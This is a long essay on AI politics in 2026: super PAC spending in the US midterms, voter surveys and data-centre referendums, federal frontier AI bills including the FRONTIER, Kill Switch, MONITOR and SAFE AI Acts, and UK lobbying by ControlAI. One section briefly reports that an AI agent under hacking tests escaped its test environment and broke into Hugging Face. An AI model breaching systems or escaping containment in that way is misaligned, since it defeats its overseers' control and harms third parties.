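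The most useful winners Public First backed were probably Wiener and Manny Rutinel, two state legislators who knew AI policy. Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Rutinel, who won Colorado's 8th district, had championed a broad AI law in the state. Public First also spent more than $1.6 million on the primary of Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly beat a progressive challenger. Sam Bankman-Fried's PAC had supported Foushee in 2022.

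The industry's worst defeat was in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC close to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7% in a state Donald Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Carson said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But Democrats won in many places that year for other reasons, including prices and the war in Iran, and they took both houses of Congress. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In Florida's 25th district, Public First's Republican arm spent $857,000 supporting Scott Singer, who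 lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future had helped with about $260,000.

Neither network could be sure what its winning candidates would do. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Public First had also run ads for Donalds, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

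Some of the industry's advertisements did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a House candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". The attacks on Bores were about his former employer and his donors. Leaving out AI makes sense for a network whose cause is unpopular, but a candidate who wins with such advertisements can't claim that voters endorsed light regulation. Flynn's advertisements in Oregon had the same weakness.

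### What voters thought about AI

Survey results seem to differ on how much AI mattered in the election. The figures below come from Rogelberg, the Cato Institute, NDTV Profit and the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, reported in June | How important are 39 issues? | AI came 29th, but had risen the most |
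| New York Times/Siena, October | Which issue matters most to your vote for Congress? | Under 1% said AI and data centres |
| Gallup | How do 11 issues rank? | AI and data centres came 10th, ahead of climate change |
| NBC exit poll, November | Were AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in your vote? | 56% said yes |
| NBC exit poll, November | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | Two thirds said more harm |

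The results are compatible because a voter can name only one issue as the most important but can call any number of them major factors. In the exit poll, even more people called government corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement major factors. The AI question also covered data centres, so a voter worried only about electricity bills would have said yes.

People who called AI and data centres a major factor in their vote were more likely to back Democrats. The issue may have won votes for the party, or people who already supported the party may have named it because they had heard Democratic candidates talk about data centres. The 1984 exit polls on the nuclear freeze were ambiguous in the same way. AI clearly became a more prominent issue during 2026, but these surveys can't show how many votes it changed.

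Even so, some members of Congress claimed a mandate. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the result an early tremor of "a much bigger AI earthquake". Senator Ed Markey, who had led the House campaigns for the nuclear freeze and the 2009 climate bill, joked that he was planning so many subpoenas that companies would need to plant forests to make up for them. Some people in the industry called the election a verdict on Trump. Robert Dahl's objection to mandates applies to both claims, because election results alone don't show why people voted as they did.

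### Data centres, jobs and catastrophe

Referendums give clearer evidence, because voters answer one question at a time. On 3 November, voters chose restriction in 40 of 41 measures on data centres across ten states, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). A later count put the total at 44 of 45. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than 1,000 people, which rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Ohio alone held 21 votes, including eleven on bans, which passed with an average of about 73%.

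These votes were a harder test of opinion than the freeze referendums of 1982, in which voters gave up nothing. A town that bans data centres loses tax revenue and possibly jobs. WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* cites the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's estimate that data centres supported 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025, including construction. But the towns that voted were not typical, because opponents had organised in many of them and a statewide coalition had helped to draft the measures. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports a statewide poll in which 55% of adults opposed building data centres in their communities, a much smaller majority than the bans received.

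In WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), voters said they were worried about rising electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. None of these concerns is about catastrophe, and addressing either kind of concern may do nothing for the other. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on extreme risks, points out that companies turned away by one town can build in another state or country. Companies can also make models more capable without more computers by improving their training methods. The danger from frontier models could therefore keep growing even if a town got everything it voted for.

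Campaigners for AI safety knew their original message had limited appeal. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), drawing on an investigation by Politico, attributes their success to replacing the abstract fear of human extinction with worries about jobs, children and data centres. The number of Democratic election advertisements mentioning data centres rose from zero between 2020 and 2024 to 659 in the 2026 campaign.

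The broader message builds a larger coalition, as the nuclear freeze's did, but the coalition's members may want different laws. A parent worried about chatbots, a warehouse worker who expects to lose a job and a homeowner with a rising power bill can all vote for the same candidate without caring whether anyone tests frontier models for their ability to help make weapons. Congress could satisfy many of them without addressing the weapons risk.

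A few winners talked about catastrophe. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of technology tycoons who build bunkers while warning that AI risks human extinction. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, favours stronger measures such as a pause in AI development. Both also talked a lot about other issues, so their victories don't show that voters support a pause.

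### Both parties or one

Public First and Leading the Future each give to both Democrats and Republicans. In July Public First Action announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress it considered supportive of AI safeguards. Giving to both parties is practical because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman said after the election. The president can also veto a bill, and Trump will be in office until January 2029.

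The same rules make the industry's task easier. If Leading the Future aims to prevent strict federal regulation, it doesn't need a majority in Congress, because a minority of senators can block it. But it does need a majority to override the state laws.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together take a more partisan and populist line, presenting AI as a fight between ordinary people and billionaires. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) reports that some Democratic strategists think the issue is ideally suited to their party. According to Gage, all 11 candidates the two groups opposed lost, an impressive record that must partly reflect a very good year for Democrats. Guardrails Alliance also opposed a Democratic incumbent, spending more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres.

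A partisan campaign could lose Republican votes that the cause will need later. Winsor says that large majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans want tougher rules for AI. Republican voters might turn against regulation if they came to see it as a Democratic project, as many did with climate policy. The populists can reply that appealing to both parties has so far produced no federal law on frontier models, and that politicians respond to fear of losing.

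Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *The Flood* that employees of AI companies will soon have enormous sums to give away when their companies go public, and that only a handful of advocacy groups are ready to receive the money. He warns that money that flows "too narrowly and visibly" provokes opponents and raises suspicion. His example is an advertising campaign against Representative Lori Trahan by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group Carson co-founded. Trahan had proposed a federal version of the strictest state rules on frontier AI in exchange for overriding many state laws. The advertisements ignored the safety rules and attacked the override, and one ended with pictures of a vigil for dead children.

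Leicht admits that he liked the draft. The advocates had defensible reasons to oppose it, because they expected better terms later and their allies in unions and child safety groups would never have accepted preemption. But Leicht is right that a legislator who offers a compromise and gets an attack campaign in return will hesitate to offer another. Leading the Future tried to do the same thing to Bores, with the opposite aim. Leicht proposes a wider range of groups, with different views and party ties, so that one tactical mistake doesn't commit the whole movement.

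### Whose interests the safety money serves

Critics say Public First's money promotes the interests of one company, Anthropic. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic had given $20 million of that, and it gave another $20 million in July. Rogelberg writes that a patchwork of state laws favours Anthropic and Public First, while a slow Congress favours Leading the Future.

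The rules Anthropic asks for, including a power to block dangerous models, would apply to Anthropic too. Strict rules can protect large companies from competition because they can afford tests and audits more easily than small ones, but the state laws passed so far put most of their duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The charge of self-interest is stronger against other policies Anthropic supports. Tighter controls on chip exports, and measures to stop rivals training their models on the output of American ones, would hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic defends both on national security grounds. A policy can benefit both a company and the public, so Anthropic's proposals deserve close scrutiny but shouldn't be rejected just because the company would gain from them.

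Neither side is fully open about its money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises the safety groups for hiding donors, but also notes that Brockman's gifts are officially personal, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

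Voters may not care about the difference between the two networks. Politico's polling found that Americans barely distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies, McHugh reports in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president*. A candidate backed by Anthropic's allies may therefore look to voters like any other candidate with technology money.

### Plans for 2028

Leading the Future finished the 2026 elections with just over $20 million and says it will spend again in 2028. Its donors may want a new approach. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

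On the other side, donors have urged Carson to run for president, and McHugh reports that he probably will. Carson has not served in Congress since 2005, few voters know his name, and his network's millions for Republican candidates would be awkward to explain in a Democratic primary. One person familiar with his plans called a run a "keyhole shot". His supporters are betting that AI will be the dominant issue by 2028, and even a losing campaign could draw national attention to catastrophic risk.

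Many of the people encouraging Carson are effective altruists, as were many of Flynn's donors. Some of Carson's supporters describe themselves as "not capital constrained". Much of their wealth comes from early jobs in AI, and Anthropic's planned sale of shares could add to it. The pandemic campaign also seemed to have almost unlimited money in early 2022, but the company that had produced most of it later failed.

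## Federal AI bills before and after the 2026 midterms

By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced many bills on frontier AI, but neither chamber had passed one. Members disagreed about what to require of developers and whether to preempt, or override, the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Democrats won both chambers in November, which strengthened the opponents of preemption. But any bill still needs Republican votes in the Senate, and President Donald Trump can veto it.

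### The attempt to ban state AI laws

Republican leaders first tried to remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones. In 2025 they added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to the budget bill that also ended many clean energy subsidies. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get around the limits on what such bills may contain by making compliance with the ban a condition for receiving money from a federal broadband programme.

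On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

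### One national rule or fifty

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Opposing state bills one at a time is slow and often fails. In 2026 the group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. CCIA's chief economist estimates that if Congress overrode the state laws, the federal budget would be roughly $600 billion better off by the end of 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends almost entirely on his assumptions about adoption and productivity.

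The number of state bills also overstates the problem for frontier developers, since most of those bills deal with other uses of AI. Only three states have frontier laws, and the second and third copied most of their text from the first. A better argument for federal rules is that the federal government can negotiate with China, which a state can't, and has classified intelligence and security-cleared staff that a state agency would struggle to match.

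Supporters of state laws reply that the states have acted and Congress hasn't. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". States can also revise their laws every year as the technology changes, while a weak federal law that displaced them might last for decades.

Many Democrats favour a federal "floor", which would displace weaker state laws but let states pass stricter ones. Under a "ceiling", states could not set stricter rules than Congress. A floor would protect people in states with no AI law, but it would give companies little relief from differing state rules, because any state could still pass a stricter law.

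### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to trade preemption for federal safety duties. Their 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act came out on 4 June 2026. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that its main duties, like those in the state laws, applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. In return, the draft barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. States could still regulate how people use AI and keep their general laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection.

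The draft would also have had the government license private organisations to check the most powerful models. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, explains why its supporters did not give the job to a federal agency. Nobody yet knows how to test a model thoroughly enough to call it safe, and they hoped private verifiers would develop the methods faster. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

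Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO and Public Citizen were among those who objected to its preemption clause. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal scholar Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

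As a single bill, it would also have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have held it up. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the sponsors therefore split it into 11 bills, each for one committee. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but by mid-September none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

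### The first FRONTIER Act

The sponsors put the safety provisions into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced on 23 July. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts them by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
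| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor every year | The same, plus assessment by a licensed verifier |

A laboratory with rich investors and few customers could avoid the main duties in the state laws but not those in this bill. The bill also defines reportable incidents more broadly than California's law does. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt.

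The verifiers would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A model expected to bring $2 trillion in benefits, with a 1% chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster, would pass because the expected loss is $1 trillion. It would fail under a rule that capped the chance of disaster at, say, one in a million. Any rule that tolerates some risk has to weigh it against something, and this one at least makes the comparison explicit. But the verifiers' judgment would depend on forecasts of benefits, which companies have an incentive to inflate, and on a dollar value for human extinction, which experts can't supply.

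Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

The Commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that, short of that threshold, the bill left developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model. ARI also objected that preemption would begin at once and never expire, although the system of private verifiers would take years to build. The bill gave developers at least a year to publish their plans. According to a more favourable reading in Policy Gradients, states would have kept most of their authority over how AI is deployed and used.

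### The break-ins of summer 2026

On 21 July, two days before the FRONTIER Act was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. According to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, the model escaped the closed test environment.

The incident gave supporters of the FRONTIER Act a reason to hurry, but it didn't produce the bill, which came from a draft already seven weeks old. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, asked for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

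Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, cited the break-in as a reason for their AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most expensive AI systems to be able to shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Defying an emergency order would cost a developer up to $20 million a day. But the bill might not cover the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems offered to customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI had not released the model, and the break-in began during a test.

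Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went much further. In September they proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency could protect the public. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes their summary, which defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or dominate humans.

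Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more specific criteria, including an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The Hugging Face agent had already met the second criterion. The bill would ban some existing models if meeting any one criterion were enough, but the ban might come too late if a system had to meet all of them.

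Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a ban because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Casar replies that slowing down is not enough if people can't control the result. A ban would address the concern about China only if other countries accepted a similar one, which an American statute can't ensure. The nuclear freeze campaign avoided this problem by asking both superpowers to stop. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that a new group, Irreplaceable, has modelled a campaign to halt frontier AI on the freeze.

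In mid-September the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed slower AI development. Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and said strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 16 September, ARI and other groups wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They cited the summer's incidents and asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

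None of this got a bill to a vote before the election. Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had already postponed its work on AI legislation. His counterpart in the House, Brett Guthrie, would not promise to take up the FRONTIER Act, according to the law firm Buchanan. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, but Johnson had said such legislation couldn't be rushed.

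### What the president did alone

Trump preferred voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, told officials to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which models to designate as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes.

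In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump, under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The following month Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This is faster than Congress could act, and Illinois won't require audits until 2028. But a voluntary accord carries no fines, and a president can abandon it.

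The government can also stretch older laws to cover AI. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Lieu called this awkward and wants a legal power written for such cases. Relying on older laws lets officials act against dangers Congress didn't foresee, but companies can't tell in advance what will get a model shut down.

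### Three proposals in December

The terms of the preemption debate changed after the election. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it would also require developers to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte did not sign on.

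Two stronger proposals followed. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and then a discussion draft. The comparison below relies mainly on Hashim and colleagues, but the revised FRONTIER Act's timetable comes from the July version.

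| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New office in the Commerce Department | New office in the Commerce Department | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Government can stop dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can block release or order an emergency halt |
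| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval conditions | Yes |
| Liability | No new regime reported | No new regime reported | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| State laws | Stricter ones survive | Stricter ones survive | Stricter ones survive |
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |
| Start | Rules within 180 days and company plans after a year, in the July version | Not reported | Emergency orders almost at once; most other duties after 18 months |

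The MONITOR Act bars developers from releasing a model until the government approves it, while the other two allow a release unless the government steps in to stop it. Requiring approval is safer if officials are competent, but it slows releases if they are short of staff. A bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, limits delay by giving the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency misses the deadline, the company may release the model.

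The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of development. It would let the Commerce Department's AI centre limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit would be hard to enforce because researchers do not agree on how to measure a model's abilities, and it would not bind foreign companies. But it would cover models that a company uses only internally, which a rule about public release would miss.

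Maloy gave conservative reasons for supporting the bill. She said it offered companies clear rules and left room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill's weakness is that even if Congress passed it in June 2027, most of its duties would not begin until December 2028, a month after that year's presidential election.

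Anthropic's position has shifted too. In October Politico published a draft bill the company was circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the first FRONTIER Act. Six weeks later Amodei outlined legislation that would put independent evaluators inside companies, let the government block unsafe models, and perhaps require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts still thought this too weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

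### Counting the votes

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 259 | 56 |
| Votes to pass a bill | 218 | 60, to end debate |
| Republicans needed | None | 4 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed | 31 | 11 |

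Winning the votes of four Republican senators is realistic. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators of both parties were close to introducing a safety bill, and an Annenberg survey cited by Hendrix found that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Overriding a veto is much harder, because a quarter of Republican senators and nearly a fifth of House Republicans would have to defy Trump. The budget procedure that avoids the 60-vote rule is little help, because it excludes most regulation and the president can still veto the result.

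A law before 2029 therefore probably needs Trump's consent, and his party's leaders have asked for preemption. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, said in the summer that they wanted it without heavy regulation. If Congress does nothing, the state laws stay in force, so the industry has a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for displacing them. Safety advocates also have a reason to bargain, because no state law now lets officials block a dangerous model. The election made a ceiling harder to pass, but Trahan gave up the main thing she had to offer Republicans when she moved to a floor.

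Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their authority. Without one, a broad bill would face the same problem that split the Great American AI Act into 11 pieces.

Congress agrees more easily on familiar subjects. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill with provisions to protect electricity customers from the cost of data centres. That month, the House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which in 2022 included the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The limits would slow Chinese developers but place no safety duties on American ones.

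Lieu still hoped to pass the kill switch bill before Congress ended its term on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

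## Labour's manifesto promise on AI and the campaign in Parliament

Britain's Labour Party took office in July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the United States, a law on frontier AI needs 60 senators and a president willing to sign it, but Labour faced neither obstacle. It held 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, so it could have passed a bill there even if 80 of its own MPs had voted against it. By convention, the unelected House of Lords doesn't vote down bills that the winning party promised in its manifesto. Yet by early December 2026 the government had not put a bill for this regulation before Parliament.

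### What happened to the promise

The pledge was half a sentence in a manifesto of more than 100 pages. Labour won 34% of the vote in a campaign mostly about living costs, the health service and 14 years of Conservative government, so few people can have voted for the party because of AI. The other half of the sentence promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. Parliament made creating them a crime in 2025. Victims of deepfakes could describe the harm, and no large company wanted to defend the practice.

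The government announces its plans for each session of Parliament in the King's Speech. In July 2024 it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer with an AI bill of his own, wrote in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* that ministers were supposed to have a draft bill ready by the end of 2024 and then to hold a consultation late in 2025. Neither had appeared by March 2026, and the King's Speech that May contained no AI bill.

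Ministers' reasons for holding back an AI bill changed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they wanted to stay in step with Donald Trump's administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, but that the government had to take the possibility seriously. By July 2026 the government was answering peers' questions about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute is a government body that tests models with the companies' consent.

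In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, blamed "competing priorities". Holmes thought ministers wrongly believed they had to choose between innovation and regulation, and cited Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of respondents wanted an independent AI regulator. Ministers also disagreed among themselves. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in October 2026 they were still struggling to settle how far the rules should go and which risks to address.

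Ministers had a reasonable case for waiting, because a law written in 2024 might have relied on a computing threshold that soon became outdated. But they could have made testing compulsory and left the technical details to later regulations. The weakness of the voluntary arrangement was clear in September 2026 when, according to Mondaq, Anthropic did not give the institute its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to test before release.

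### ControlAI's method

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to ban superintelligent AI, lobbied individual legislators to hold the government to its promise. In December 2024 its staff began writing to MPs and peers they had never met. They briefed those who agreed to meet on the risk of human extinction, then asked them to sign a public statement. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that leading scientists and company heads have called the extinction risk a global priority, and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to deliver the regulation it promised.

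By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it later signed.

ControlAI then asked its supporters to do more. In January 2026, Philip Hunt, a Labour peer who thanked the group for its help, opened a Lords debate on a moratorium. He argued that Britain should lead, since Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). In March, Sobel and other MPs proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

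Peers later proposed similar powers, and the government rejected them. The Cabinet Office said that Britain couldn't "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* The objection holds for models running abroad, but it is a weak one against a power over British data centres. Ministers might need that power during an attack that used those centres.

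ControlAI also gave the public an online tool for writing to their representatives. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or one per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Friends of the Earth's climate campaign had needed only about 200 postcards per MP, but its subject was more familiar.

Finally, ControlAI drafted its own bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It presented the draft to the prime minister's office before looking for an MP to introduce it.

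### Why ControlAI lobbied instead of spending on elections

British law would not have allowed ControlAI to campaign as the American AI super PACs did. In the year before the 2024 election, a registered campaign group outside the parties could spend at most £762,128 nationwide, and no more than £17,553 of that in any one constituency. A group campaigning locally for or against a candidate could spend only £700 unless the candidate authorised more, which would then count towards the candidate's own limit of roughly £17,000 to £21,000 for the last weeks of the campaign. Parliament has also banned political advertising on television and radio.

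The AI super PACs spent over 1,000 times as much on Alex Bores's primary in New York as a British group could spend in one constituency. Britain also has no public primaries for a donor to target, because parties choose their own candidates.

The limits apply to spending that people could reasonably regard as an attempt to influence votes. They don't apply to the salary of someone who briefs MPs between elections, so a campaign with money but few members gets more from hiring lobbyists than from spending on elections. The limits protect MPs from the kind of attack Bores faced, but they also leave an MP who ignores the risks of AI with little to fear from people who worry about them.

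The AI industry has far better access to ministers than ControlAI does. An evaluation of ControlAI by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum counted 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies they may regulate, and the count doesn't show what anyone said. But ministers decide which bills the government introduces, and ControlAI spent most of its effort on backbenchers and peers.

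### What the signatures were worth

The two evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclosed this conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on their draft. They compared ControlAI's recruitment of legislators with that of eight other British campaigns, looking at speed, staff and starting advantages. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient recruiters, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

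The evaluation measures the resources used only in staff. ControlAI had 9 to 15 full-time employees, about three of whom worked on the British Parliament. The table uses the evaluation's figures for ControlAI and three of the other campaigns. But it leaves out ControlAI's 32 supporters in the devolved legislatures, which have no power to pass the law ControlAI wants. A staff-year is one person working on Parliament for a year.

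| Campaign | Westminster supporters | Time | Staff on Parliament | Supporters per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 | 16 months | About 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 246 | 5½ years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 1 year | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth, for the Climate Change Act | 412 | 3½ years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

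On this count, ControlAI did well but no better than Zero Hour. The evaluators reasonably point out that ControlAI started with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject, while Zero Hour had 75,000 registered supporters and a cause Parliament already accepted. But Friends of the Earth has the lowest figure in the table, and it still got the law it campaigned for. How fast a campaign collects names is a poor guide to whether it will succeed, so the evaluation supports its claim about speed much better than its claim about value for money.

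Signing the statement also required little of Labour MPs, since they only had to support their own manifesto and the statement didn't mention a ban. The evaluators still rated it a demanding request because the subject was new and legislators had to put their names to a warning about extinction. Ministers could not easily sign it because they must publicly support government policy.

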